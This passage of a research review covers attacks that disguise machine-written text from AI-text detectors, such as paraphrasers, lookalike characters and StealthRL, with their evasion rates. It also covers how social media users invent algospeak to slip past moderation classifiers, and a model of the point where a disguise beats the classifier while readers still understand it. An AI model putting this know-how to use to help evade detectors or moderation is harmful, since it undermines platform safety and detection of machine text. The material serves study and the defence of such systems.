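Zhou and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off between evading detection and preserving meaning. The success rate rises with perplexity across the five versions, but perplexity doesn't measure whether the text kept its meaning.

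Removing the similarity limit strengthened the attack by just over one percentage point. The limit is probably too loose to block much, though the small gain could also mean that preserving meaning barely hinders the attack. The 40% cap on words changed made no difference, presumably because the attack seldom reached it. Dropping the part-of-speech check weakened the attack, although it gave the search more words to choose from. Differences of a point or two may be noise, as the researchers say of the white-box results.

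### Evasion, quality and computing cost

*TH-Bench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six humanising attacks under the same conditions, using 13 detectors and six collections of text. It measured evasion, text quality and the computing power required, and no attack did best on all three.

The table shows their results on student essays, with one detector as an example. A sentence encoder computes the similarity scores. Recursion runs the paraphraser DIPPER five times in a row, TOBLEND builds sentences from candidate words generated by several language models, and RAFT uses a language model to generate candidate replacements for selected words.

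| Attack | AUC of Fast-DetectGPT | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | – | 16.8 |
| Rewriting by GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.88 | 16.6 |
| DIPPER | 0.96 | 0.87 | 33.7 |
| Recursion | 0.77 | 0.52 | 58.2 |
| TOBLEND | 0.77 | 0.66 | 36.1 |
| RAFT | 0.71 | 0.98 | 27.5 |
| HMGC | 0.36 | 0.87 | 62.5 |
| HMGC with a mismatched surrogate | 0.93 | 0.99 | 22.8 |

RAFT did better than Recursion and TOBLEND in every column, but it was slow, taking 405 seconds in one comparison where DIPPER took 47. Its advantage held only against some detectors, and a detector fine-tuned on similar texts still had an AUC of 0.998 after the attack. HMGC and TOBLEND used the most memory, at about 60 and 80 gigabytes.

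HMGC had the largest effect on Fast-DetectGPT, but only when its surrogate, the local detector that guides it, was trained on the same kind of text. Zheng and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic for someone who wants to disguise a single document. When the surrogate was trained on academic writing, HMGC barely changed the essays, which remained almost as detectable as before.

The reverse mismatch was worse for the attacker. With a surrogate trained on essays, stories and news, HMGC made many changes to scientific and technical texts. Similarity dropped to 0.77 and perplexity doubled, yet Fast-DetectGPT's AUC only fell from 0.83 to 0.80. The attack did somewhat better against simpler detectors based on word probabilities, but most of the damage to the texts did little to help it evade stronger ones.

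Zheng and colleagues describe evasion, quality and computation as an "impossibility triangle". When they raised the share of words that RAFT could change from 5% to 25%, evasion improved, but quality fell and run time increased. Still, their attempts to improve the attacks suggest that the published versions are not close to any real limit. When they had TOBLEND choose the best proposed word instead of a random one, its similarity on scientific texts rose from 0.65 to 0.74, and they report that it evaded detectors no less often.

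### Where the similarity scores fail

All these estimates of lost meaning are only as reliable as the score used to measure it. SilverSpeak, an attack that replaces letters with nearly identical characters from other alphabets, is an extreme case. A person reading the result on a screen sees almost the same text, but a language model receives many of the words as unfamiliar strings of characters.

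When Wang, Shen and colleagues replaced 30% of the characters with lookalikes, BERTScore fell to 0.338, the lowest value in their comparison. Their language-model judge still rated the preservation of meaning at 4.62 out of 5. A minimum BERTScore of 0.85 would therefore rule out a disguise that barely hinders a human reader. The automatic scores in the 2024 misinformation competition also underestimated how well text with lookalike characters keeps its meaning.

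The opposite error, passing a text whose meaning has changed, is more serious. Wang, Shen and colleagues took the sentence "The vaccine was effective in adults but ineffective in children" and swapped the two groups. The two versions scored 0.934 on BERTScore and 0.994 with a sentence encoder. In another of their five examples, the winner and loser of a match trade places. The lowest BERTScore among the five is 0.917, so all would pass the 0.90 floor that made DEPO useless, and all score higher than the average plain paraphrase. The comparison with paraphrases is rough because those were whole passages, but swapping one pair of names in a whole passage would probably lower the score even less.

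The researchers use these examples to argue for BERTScore. Over 143 pairs with such changes, BERTScore fell by 8.9% on average and the sentence encoder's score by 3.9%. When the change swapped who did what to whom, the scores fell by 6.1% and 0.5%, respectively. BERTScore fell more in both cases, but the researchers acknowledge that the two scales are not directly comparable. If an attack requires a minimum similarity score, however, a fall protects the meaning only if it takes the score below that minimum.

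Different measures can also rank the same attacks differently. Ranganath and Ramesh scored their texts in four ways. One was two-way entailment, in which a model estimates how likely it is that the rewrite follows from the original and that the original follows from the rewrite. The lower estimate is the score, so it falls if the rewrite drops or adds a claim.

| Measure | Plain paraphrase | StealthRL | Lookalike characters (10% replaced) |
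|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder | 0.974 | 0.901 | 0.923 |
| BERTScore | 0.926 | 0.868 | 0.773 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.967 | 0.316 | 0.847 |
| Language model as judge (1–5) | 4.06 | 2.64 | 2.92 |

StealthRL got an average of 97.6% of its texts past four detectors set to allow 1% false alarms, compared with 71.6% for plain paraphrasing. Its sentence-encoder similarity was 0.07 lower than paraphrasing's, and its two-way entailment score was two-thirds lower. StealthRL scored well above the lookalike characters on BERTScore but below them on the other three measures. It was trained to keep its sentence-encoder score high, which may be why that score fell so little.

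Scores from language-model judges don't settle how much meaning is lost. In one study, the judge rated lookalike text at 4.62. In another, a different model rated it at 2.92, even though that study had replaced fewer characters. In the DEPO study, the judge rated the texts from DEPO at 4.94 and those from the attack trained for evasion alone at 4.89. By that measure, the floor preserved almost no additional meaning. But the judge was asked only about equivalence, not about the quality of the prose. The unconstrained version of the passage about the rower keeps the main fact but ends clumsily, saying that she "clarified she'd actually finished 20th, not won, gold". Wang, Shen and colleagues leave human assessment to future work.

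Checking particular facts avoids some of these problems. Wang, Zhu and Chen used a program to check whether the numbers, names and quoted phrases in 20 machine-written texts still appeared after 11 commercial humanisers had rewritten them. Each tool changed or dropped at least one item in 35% to 65% of the texts. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, many of which were sample wordings rather than anyone's actual words. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. The program also misses some changes. When a humaniser turned advice to rest two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, the program found a "2" elsewhere in the text and counted the number as preserved.

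Across the 11 tools, those that kept more of these items tended to evade detectors less, with a correlation of −0.46. With so few tools and texts, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.65 to 0.08, so there may be no relationship. The two tools that evaded detectors least altered items in 55% and 45% of the texts, while one of the three best at evasion altered them in 35%.

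## Where do communities' evasive words come from?

Communities' evasive words come from users who think a platform has removed or hidden posts because of particular words. Someone tries a substitute, other users copy it, and it either becomes a convention or falls out of use. Attacks such as BAE use a classifier's scores to help choose words, but users see only what happens to their posts, so they have to guess whether a word was responsible and, if so, which one.

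### How a substitute becomes a shared word

A platform can remove a post, or leave it on its author's profile but show it to few people. Users call the second outcome shadow-banning and usually infer it from a drop in views. Views matter especially on TikTok because an algorithm picks most of what people watch, and having followers doesn't guarantee an audience (Lorenz, 2022, *Internet ‘algospeak’ is changing our language in real time*). But a video can also get few views because few people like it, so a drop is weak evidence of suppression.

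Users then form beliefs about the cause, which researchers call folk theories. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) points out that TikTok, YouTube and Twitch publish no lists of words to avoid. Lorenz reports that big TikTok creators made their own lists, in shared documents with hundreds of words they believed the app penalised. Some people also avoid innocent words that have a second meaning. Twitch treats "cracker" as a slur, and a community manager told Lorenz that streamers had to say "saltines" when they meant actual crackers.

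Some substitutes arise by accident. TikTok users disguised "lesbian" as "le$bean", which the app's text-to-speech voice read aloud as "le dollar bean". Kendra Calhoun, a linguistic anthropologist, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that a lesbian couple's video popularised the phrase and that lesbian users adopted it as a name for themselves. It had become a joke and a sign of membership as well as a disguise.

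"Unalive" came from a children's Spider-Man cartoon, according to WBUR's *How algorithms are changing the way we talk* (2026). Adam Aleksic, a linguist who wrote a 2025 book on algospeak, told the Illinois broadcaster WILL that the word became a meme in 2013 and appeared in another meme, about the game Roblox, in 2018. TikTok users who discussed mental health then adopted it because they needed a way to share their stories.

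Evasive words can spread well beyond the moderation that prompted them, because people can copy them without ever having had a post removed. Hughes and colleagues describe users who put asterisks in seemingly harmless words just in case, and others who disguise words on Tumblr, which they say does not monitor text.

### Interviews with 19 creators

Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug asked TikTok creators about these choices in a study published in 2023. In June 2022 they compiled 70 examples of algospeak from news articles and from posts on Twitter, Reddit and TikTok. They searched TikTok for each example, chose up to ten videos that used it in its coded sense, and wrote to 198 creators. Nineteen agreed to an interview. They were 19 to 32 years old, 15 lived in the United States, and 16 were white. They had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers and made videos on subjects ranging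 from sex education to comedy and books.

The creators either copied their substitutes from other videos or invented them. They learned what to avoid by reading the rules, watching other creators and trying things out. Klug later said in iMEdD's *How journalism tiptoes around algospeak’s grocery store* that users try to work out whether the caption, the speech or the picture triggered the moderation. Most of the 19 concluded that TikTok looked for keywords in written text, so they disguised words mainly in captions, hashtags and on-screen text. Those who suspected it also scanned speech might whisper a word or replace it with a gesture.

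They gave four main reasons for using algospeak:

- Moderation ignored context. A creator who made educational videos about sexual assault said that TikTok had flagged one as harassment because it contained the word "harassment".
- Removals seemed random, and creators often couldn't connect them to anything in the video.
- Moderation seemed inaccurate. A sex educator lost a diagram of a vulva while explicit videos stayed up.
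- TikTok seemed biased against some groups, including LGBTQ, Black and disabled people.

Most creators thought algospeak worked, and one put its success rate at 90%. Many thought TikTok gradually learned what the substitutes meant, which forced creators to find new ones. But some doubted that algospeak was always necessary. One creator, who talked openly about abortion rights, was surprised that others disguised the word "abortion", and another admitted to "speculating" about what TikTok censored.

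The interviews are good evidence of why people use algospeak, but they can't show how well it works. The researchers had no access to TikTok's moderation decisions and did not compare matching videos with and without the disguised words. They also recruited only people who already used algospeak, and fewer than one in ten of those they contacted took part.

Whatever the creators believed, TikTok's search function evidently recognised at least some of the codes by mid-2022. For three of the 70 terms, it returned no videos and instead displayed a reminder of TikTok's rules or a crisis helpline.

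### Are users right to fear removal?

For *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024) surveyed 627 people in the UK who had posted on TikTok. They listed 13 kinds of sensitive content, such as sex education, swearing and posts about minority experiences. Respondents said which kinds they had posted, which kinds TikTok had removed or they believed it had suppressed, and which they thought the rules prohibited. Users from marginalised groups often felt that TikTok censored posts that its rules allowed.

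This survey also measures beliefs, and the researchers acknowledge that using the word "censorship" may have influenced the answers. They cite stronger evidence from TikTok documents leaked to the news site Netzpolitik, which show that moderators deliberately limited the reach of content featuring disabled people. In an earlier survey they describe, which covered several platforms, Black and trans users reported losing rule-abiding posts about their own experiences, while the posts that conservative users lost had often broken rules on hate speech or misinformation.

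Some wrongful suppression has happened, but it is much harder to show that a particular word causes it. For example, Aleksic told Reuters that TikTok suppresses the word "kill", but outsiders can't easily check this without a published list.

### Seven kinds of disguise

In *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, Fillies and Paschke (2024) sorted 69 of the 70 collected examples into seven classes. The table shows the number in each class. The sunflower example comes from Lorenz's article, and the others come from Fillies and Paschke.

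| Kind of disguise | Number of terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change to an unknown spelling | 17 | "auti$m" for "autism" |
| Change to the spelling of another word | 5 | "corn" for "porn" |
| Abbreviation | 5 | "SA" for "sexual assault" |
| Picture | 21 | A sunflower emoji for "Ukraine" |
| Paraphrase | 3 | "unalive" for "kill" |
| Existing word with a new meaning | 7 | "accountant" for "sex worker" |
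| Similar sound | 11 | "blink in lio" for "link in bio" |

The collection relied partly on news articles, so its numbers don't measure how common each kind is on TikTok. Some terms also combine several kinds.

Fillies and Paschke left out one term, apparently "fake body", because it had no clear plain equivalent. Some creators added the phrase to videos of people in revealing clothes, hoping that an automated system would not count them as nude. It was meant only for the classifier, so human viewers had nothing to decode.

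Calhoun and Alexia Fawcett also arrived at seven categories in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, a 2023 study of TikTok, but they sorted terms by linguistic process. Fillies and Paschke class "unalive" as a paraphrase, while Calhoun and Fawcett class it as a new use of the prefix "un-". "Seggs" changes the final consonants of "sex" to similar ones pronounced with the vocal cords vibrating. Both schemes cover unrelated words used as substitutes, such as "accountant".

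Those replacements are the hardest for readers to understand. Someone who has never seen "auti$m" can work it out because most of the letters are there. "Unalive" is unfamiliar, but readers can infer its meaning from its parts. Nothing in "accountant" hints at its hidden meaning, and the word makes sense when taken literally, so a reader who doesn't know the code may not notice it.

### The "mascara" misunderstanding

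TikTok users were talking about their romantic and sexual experiences as if they were talking about mascara, and in January 2023 the actress Julia Fox publicly misread the code. Mouriquand (2023), in *What is the #MascaraTrend*, explains that "mascara" usually meant a partner, but that some people had begun to use it to describe sexual assault. The hashtag had more than 100 million views.

One man posted that he had once given a girl mascara, and that she and her friend had decided to try it without his consent. Fox thought he meant make-up and commented, "Idk why but I don't feel bad for u lol." He asked if she didn't feel bad that he had been sexually assaulted. Other users criticised her, and she apologised.

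The mention of consent was a clue, but the post still made some sense as a complaint about borrowed make-up. Document Journal (2023) reports that many other users said they hadn't known the code either. TikTok shows each person a different selection of videos, so a word that is common in one person's feed may never appear in another's. Document Journal also quotes the complaint that staying ahead of moderation requires ever newer words, some of which the audience won't know. Experiments are needed to measure how often readers understand such words, but Fox's mistake shows that an ordinary user can misunderstand a code that is popular on the same app.

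An article in The Conversation says that the code seemed to let many survivors disclose experiences they would not otherwise have shared, and that some professionals who work with survivors welcomed this. Others worried that the joking tone and vague wording trivialised assault.

Eddie Ungless, who led the UK survey, makes a similar objection in *Sexual violence and algospeak, or my case against grape* (2025). Coded words make it harder for people seeking support to find posts about sexual violence, and for people who want to avoid such posts to filter them out. Ungless also thinks self-censorship reinforces the taboo on the subject, and would rather see platforms and advocacy groups discuss the moderation itself.

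### The same methods for different purposes

Ungless's post also summarises a newer survey of why TikTok users disguise words. The main factor was the type of content, and users often disguised words on subjects they believed the platform moderated. For some groups, particularly Black users, it was also a chance to be creative with language.

People who discuss health often use algospeak reluctantly. The founder of a company that stores umbilical cord blood told Lorenz that she replaced words such as "period" and "vagina" in her captions, although the odd spellings made her feel unprofessional. News organisations use algospeak too. Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle told iMEdD that she trains journalists to use it in their scripts and to search for it so that they don't miss posts on some topics.

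People who spread harmful material have the same reasons to avoid detection. Lorenz reports that anti-vaccine groups on Facebook renamed themselves "dance party" or "dinner party" in 2021, and that influencers with similar views called vaccinated people "swimmers". Hughes and colleagues note that people with racist views may use the same kinds of emoji and respelling that others use to talk about racism.

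A word alone doesn't show why the writer used it. Marzano points out that a comment containing "rape" might come from someone inciting violence or from a survivor. A coded substitute is just as ambiguous, so a moderator who knows the code still has to read the rest of the comment.

### How bans led to new hashtags

The most detailed measurements of evasive spelling over time come from Instagram. In 2012, after press reports about pages that promoted eating disorders, Instagram banned several associated hashtags. Some users switched to altered spellings of the banned tags.

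Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech collected 6.5 million related posts from January 2011 to November 2014. They found 17 hashtags that Instagram had banned or restricted, and 672 altered spellings of them. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) then analysed the 2.4 million posts that contained at least one of these tags. In 51% of them, users included an altered spelling but none of the originals.

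Stewart and colleagues measured each spelling's edit distance from the original. "Seggs", for example, is three single-character edits from "sex". Spellings one edit away were the most common overall and appeared in 41% of the posts. Those three or four edits away each appeared in about 10%, and their share grew markedly after the ban.

Newcomers drove the change, arriving with the newest spellings and using them less as time went on. Stewart and colleagues modeled the odds that a post contained an altered spelling, using its date, the time since the member's first post and the time until the member's last. Their coefficients imply that a member who joined a year later than another had about 32% higher odds at the same stage of an equally long membership. Any one member's odds fell by about 11% over a year.

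The spellings may also have had a social purpose. Members who stayed in the community longer overall were more likely to use them, and posts with more heavily altered tags got more likes. But a comparison with Twitter suggests that the ban mattered, since altered spellings did not increase rapidly there over the same period. The two platforms differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the ban had an effect. The researchers collected the posts in late 2014. If Instagram had by then deleted more posts with the original tags than with altered ones, the altered spellings would look more common than they were.

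Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that Chancellor's team found more mentions of self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts in posts with altered tags than in posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders. This comparison can't establish the headline's further claim that banning words makes things worse, because people in greater distress may have been more determined to keep posting after the ban. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing anyone who selected them links to sources of help.

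The cycle has since moved beyond spelling. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of video platforms respond when a term is banned. They first alter its spelling. If the platform bans that spelling too, they create another or adopt an ordinary word, which the platform can't block without also blocking innocent posts. They also use pictures and music. In one illustration, a video combines an empty bowl, the word "breakfast", a song about wanting a perfect body and an ambiguous hashtag. Each part is harmless alone, but together they promote an eating disorder to viewers who know the references.

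Shaveet and colleagues propose a new kind of dataset but do not measure how fast the cycle runs. They want people who regularly encounter such videos to keep adding examples, and eating disorder specialists to judge them. They note that research on the subject can take more than one or two years to publish, by which time the references have changed.

### From disguise to ordinary slang

Many substitutes disappear quickly, but a few outlast their original purpose. Hughes and colleagues write that "unalive" has become an established word, which some people now regard as just TikTok or Gen Z slang. Calhoun says it is easy to find on Twitter too. The word has also spread offline, and Aleksic opens his book with an example. In 2024, Seattle's Museum of Pop Culture used it in a display about the musician Kurt Cobain, who killed himself in 1994.

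These examples show that people use the word even where no algorithm would penalise "kill" or "suicide", but they don't show how common it is in everyday speech. Words can also travel in the other direction. "Accountant" already meant "sex worker" before TikTok existed, according to Calhoun, and the app introduced it to new communities.

Popularity makes an evasive word easier to understand but also easier to detect. Lorenz reports that some users believed platforms had begun to flag "seggs" as well as "sex". The linguist Gretchen McCulloch told her the result was a game of "whack-a-mole". A similar problem arose in 2022, when people began to use "camping" as a code for travelling to another US state for an abortion. Hughes and colleagues quote a critic who objected that "a code isn't a code if you tell everybody what the code is".

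### Older codes and dog whistles

People disguised their language to avoid punishment long before social media. Hughes and colleagues compare algospeak to "anti-languages" such as thieves' cant, which let members of a marginalised group talk among themselves. Early internet users replaced letters with numbers to get past word filters in chat rooms.

In China, political censorship has produced a cycle much like the one on Instagram, with critics inventing new expressions as censors block old ones. People joked that President Xi Jinping looked like Winnie the Pooh, and the authorities banned these references. Others wrote the Chinese words for "narrow-necked bottle", *xì jǐng píng*, which sound like Xi's name. Researchers have since used algorithms to generate soundalikes for the Chinese platform Weibo. The stakes are higher than on TikTok because, as Hughes and colleagues note, posts criticising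 a government can lead to prison in some countries.

Algospeak also differs from a dog whistle, a phrase that seems ordinary to most people but carries an extra message for a particular group. A standard example is "wonder-working power", from George W. Bush's 2003 State of the Union address. Most listeners heard only a rhetorical flourish, but many evangelical Christians recognised a line from a hymn. Speakers use a dog whistle to hide a message from other people and can deny having meant it, whereas most algospeak users want other people to understand them and are hiding their meaning from software.

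Fillies and colleagues build this difference into their model of algospeak. They assume that someone spreading toxic messages wants to reach as many people as possible, so a disguise that most readers can't understand defeats its purpose. They class such a disguise as coded language instead of algospeak. Hughes and colleagues define algospeak more loosely and think that people use it, as they use slang, to deliberately include some people and exclude others.

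Some codes hide their meaning from both classifiers and people. The eating-disorder videos get past automated filters, but they also hide their message from parents, clinicians and anyone else outside the group. A code can also stop excluding people as it spreads. Most readers won't understand a new code that only a few people know, but once millions know it, the classifier is the only audience it might still exclude.

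## When does a coded message stop being understood?

A coded message fails once most of its intended readers can't work out what it means. Fillies and colleagues call this limit the Majority Understandable Modulation (MUM) and estimated it by testing language models on disguised sentences. Replacing a single word with an unfamiliar code word was usually enough to make the models lose the meaning, well before they stopped flagging the sentence as misinformation. A community that already knew the codes could understand much more heavily disguised sentences. Human readers have taken part only in related tests, where they decoded some disguises far better than a language model did.

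### Conversation as a joint action

MUM builds on the work of the psychologist Herbert Clark. In *Using language*, Clark (1996) describes language use as a joint action, which people can only carry out by coordinating, like two pianists playing a duet. When Alan asks Barbara whether she has seen his dog, he succeeds only if she works out what he means, and he chooses his words to help her do so.

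When Alan asks Barbara a question, she is the addressee. Connie, who is part of the conversation but isn't being asked, is a side participant. Everyone else who hears Alan is an overhearer, either a bystander, who is openly present, or an eavesdropper, who listens without his knowledge. Alan has no duty to make himself clear to overhearers and may even try to shut them out, for example by asking Barbara whether she has seen "you-know-what" when Damon is standing nearby.

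Fillies and colleagues treat the moderation classifier as a bystander, because users know it is there and try to hide their meaning from it. Classical cryptography instead hides the text's meaning from people and leaves it readable by machines that have the key. Unlike Damon, the classifier can also stop the message from reaching anyone.

When Alan says "you-know-what" to Barbara, she can tell what he has in mind only if they have enough common ground. Clark's chapter *Common ground* defines this as the sum of two people's mutual knowledge, beliefs and suppositions. For knowledge to be mutual, both people must have it and each must have grounds for thinking that the other does. Some common ground is personal and comes from shared experience. The rest is communal, and people infer it from membership of a group such as New Zealanders, eye doctors or baseball fans.

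A word can mean different things in different communities, so a coded message can be misread by people outside the community that uses it. On TikTok, "mascara" had a coded meaning, but Julia Fox took the word literally. She later explained that she "wasn't on that side of TikTok", according to The Martlet's *TikTok language’s impact on the way we discuss serious issues is dangerous*.

Speakers therefore have to estimate what their audience knows. Clark describes a study by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss in which Columbia University students judged how many other students could name various public figures from pictures. Their estimates correlated closely with actual recognition (0.95). But students who could name General Alexander Haig thought he was much better known than the other students did. Someone who uses a code every day may likewise overestimate how many people know it.

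In conversation, a puzzled reply would soon reveal that a coded message had not been understood. In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use "grounding" to mean the process by which people establish that they have understood each other. A creator who posts a video to strangers gets much less of this feedback, and often only after many people have watched it.

### The falling curve and the MUM point

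Let d be the amount of modulation, which means how much of a text the writer has altered, and let U(d) be the share of the audience that can still recover the meaning. Fillies and colleagues expect U to stay high for small alterations and then fall along an S-shaped curve:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(a(d − b)))

The number b is the amount of alteration at which half the audience understands the message. When d equals b, the exponent is zero and U is 1/2. The number a sets how steeply understanding falls around that point. Common ground raises b, because a community that knows the codes can understand more heavily altered messages. Its curve therefore lies further to the right.

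To find the MUM point for an audience, Fillies and colleagues first find the smallest d at which fewer than half of that audience understands a given text. This value is b if the curve fits. They then average the values over many texts. The same text can therefore be beyond the limit for one audience and well within it for another.

The classifier has a curve of its own. D(d) is the probability that it flags the text, and this should also fall as the disguise gets heavier. A speaker who wants as many people as possible to receive and understand the message chooses d to maximise

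U(d) · (1 − D(d))

Suppose a classifier has a 40% chance of flagging a post that 70% of readers would understand. If flagged posts reach nobody, the expected share of the audience that sees and understands the post is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. This calculation leaves out people who never find the post because it lacks the words they search for, a problem that *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* raises in connection with advice on safer drug use.

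The product's maximum depends on whether detection or understanding falls first. If detection falls first, there is a range where the classifier misses most messages but most readers still understand them, which Fillies and colleagues call the algospeak zone. If understanding falls first, most readers no longer understand the text by the time the classifier stops flagging it.

### 700 disguised sentences

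To test these ideas, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words, each making a common false claim about COVID-19, such as that masks starve the brain of oxygen. GPT-4o classified each sentence as misinformation and identified the six words that contributed most to that classification. A researcher then disguised these words, starting with the most influential, to make five versions of each sentence, with about 10% to about 50% of the sentence disguised. Repeating this for each of the seven kinds of disguise in Fillies and Paschke's scheme gave 20 × 5 × 7 = 700 items.

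Seven language models served as both detectors and readers: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-VL-32B and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. As detectors, they classified each statement as containing misinformation or not. As readers, they had to restore each altered word, and an answer counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original word.

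Fillies and colleagues then checked whether the detection and understanding scores each fell steadily as the disguise got heavier, across 49 combinations of seven models and seven kinds of disguise. They report a statistically significant fall in detection in 42 combinations and in understanding in 33. The paper's tables add up to 45 and 34, but either count supports the prediction that both scores fall.

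Ministral and Qwen showed no significant decline in understanding for code words, probably because their understanding collapsed at the first code word and could drop little further. Their fitted curves reach the halfway point at only 0.50 words. The smaller count for understanding therefore doesn't mean that the readers coped better.

The table shows where the two curves reach 50% for GPT-4o-mini, the model the paper examines most closely. The paper treats each level as one altered word, but in a 15-word sentence a level is closer to one and a half altered words.

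| Kind of disguise | Understanding halves at | Detection halves at |
|---|---|---|
| Change to an unknown spelling | Beyond 5 words | Beyond 5 words |
| Similar sound | Beyond 5 words | 5.20 words |
| Change to the spelling of another word | 4.59 words | 4.18 words |
| Abbreviation | 4.07 words | 4.33 words |
| Picture | 1.46 words | 3.78 words |
| Existing word with a new meaning | 0.85 words | 2.71 words |
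| Paraphrase | 0.76 words | 4.43 words |

Understanding lasted longest when the altered word still resembled the original. For pictures, repurposed words and paraphrases, understanding halved long before detection did. A sentence about masks and death still looks like misinformation even with one odd word in it, so a detector can flag it without decoding that word.

The figure for paraphrases probably reflects the test more than the disguise. A phrase such as "no longer alive" is clear, but a reader asked for the original word might answer "dead" when the researcher had started from "die". The formula defines U by whether readers understand the meaning, but the experiment measured whether they could name the original word. Readers can often do the first without the second, so the experiment may underestimate U.

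### What common ground is worth

The fitted curves for GPT-4o-mini show how much depends on knowing the code. For existing words with new meanings, which the paper calls code words, they are

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.53(d − 0.85)))

D(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(1.48(d − 2.71)))

The fourth column of the table below gives the speaker's product with these curves. The last two columns show a hypothetical case in which the readers belong to a community that knows the codes. In this case, b rises from 0.85 to 4, while the detection curve and the steepness of the understanding curve stay the same.

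| Code words | U, codes unknown | 1 − D | U · (1 − D) | U, codes known (b = 4) | U · (1 − D), codes known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With unknown codes, the product peaks at about 0.03, near 0.65 code words. With just one code word, most readers no longer understand the message, yet the detector still flags 93% of the sentences. With known codes, the product peaks at about 0.72, near 3.5 code words. Writers have to replace whole words, so they would do best with three, which gives a product of 0.60.

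Common ground with readers helps a speaker only to the extent that the classifier hasn't learned the same codes. If the classifier's curve moved to the right by the same 3.15 words as the readers' curve, the two curves would be as far apart as before, and the best product would again be 0.03.

Respelling shows what happens when the classifier also recognises the convention. At the highest level, GPT-4o-mini could still restore most of the altered words, but it also flagged more than 80% of the sentences. The product of evasion and understanding therefore stays below 0.20 even if every reader understands. Fillies and colleagues point out that substitutions such as "3" for "e" are widely used conventions, which language models recognise too. A product just under 0.20 would still be several times the best value for unknown code words, so a transparent disguise can reach more people than an obscure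 one even though the classifier catches it more often.

In the other models, understanding of code words also halved before detection did. Understanding halved at 0.50 to 1.17 code words, depending on the model, and detection halved at 1.67 to 3.70.

### Problems with the thresholds

The threshold of 3.70 is for GPT-4o-mini, but another table in the same paper lists it as 2.71. The lower value fits the rest of the paper better. Fillies and colleagues write that 80% of the sentences evaded detection at the fourth level. With the steepness given above, a threshold of 2.71 predicts 87% and one of 3.70 predicts 61%. Using 3.70 in the worked example would lower the peaks from 0.03 to about 0.01 for unknown codes and from 0.72 to about 0.42 for known ones, so knowing the codes would still make a large difference.

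Some of the other thresholds are unusable. The curves fit respellings poorly, and for GPT-4o and Grok they give a negative number of words as the point where understanding halves. Ministral and Qwen share five of the seven understanding thresholds to four decimal places, which is surprising for two unrelated models and may indicate an error. Each curve is also fitted to only six points, one for the unaltered sentences and one for each level.

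A deeper limitation of the design is that the same models served as both detectors and readers. Algospeak depends on readers who know something the classifier doesn't, but here the readers had no extra knowledge of the code. The experiment could therefore show how well outsiders understand an unfamiliar code, but it included no insiders, so the value b = 4 has to be hypothetical.

Fillies and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say experiments with people are still needed to confirm the findings. They acknowledge that it covers one topic in one language and uses disguises that a researcher wrote for it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may recognize more codes, which would move both curves.

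### Tests with human readers

People seem to be good at decoding disguises that leave traces of the original words. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), three native speakers restored 500 Korean sentences that the researchers had disguised with a set of rules. They consistently scored in the 90s out of 100, beating a language model fine-tuned on such disguises by 18 points on BERTScore and 46 points on a measure of matching character sequences. If this gap also holds for English respellings, tests that use language models in place of human readers would underestimate how much people understand.

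*Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) reports that four annotators gave disguised Chinese sentences an average of 3.94 out of 5 for readability. However, the researchers discarded sentences that scored below 3, so the average doesn't show how often a disguise made the text unreadable.

People can also understand disguised messages that classifiers almost never catch. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) reports that readers recognised disguised harmful content more than 86% of the time, while automated moderation systems detected it less than 1% of the time. The product in the formula is therefore at least 0.85, far above the highest value on GPT-4o-mini's curves for unknown code words.

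None of these three studies tested words whose meaning depends on belonging to a group. The closest evidence comes from a game in which one player describes abstract shapes and the others try to pick the right one out of 12. Over the rounds, each group settles on its own short nicknames for them. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) showed the messages from such games to people who had not played.

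These outsiders chose the right shape 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. They tended to do slightly worse with messages from the last round, after the nicknames had formed, though the size of this effect was uncertain. The shape being described affected how easy a nickname was to understand more than the round did. Nicknames that resembled other groups' descriptions of the same shapes were much easier to understand. A computer model that matches text with images did better than chance but worse than the outsiders.

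The researchers then picked ten games with especially idiosyncratic nicknames and recruited 196 new outsiders. Half of them saw one game's messages in the original order and half saw them shuffled. Seeing the messages in order roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, enough to raise a 60% success rate to about 77%. Having played in the original game multiplied the odds by more than four, although the players may also have tried harder than the outsiders.

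An outsider on TikTok has a harder task than an outsider in this game, because TikTok has no list of 12 possible meanings to choose from. The players also had no reason to hide what they meant. But Boyce and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Clark and Edward Schaefer in which pairs of people tried to hide their meaning, and overhearers could often still identify what the pairs were talking about.

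## Do engineered disguises resemble the ones people write?

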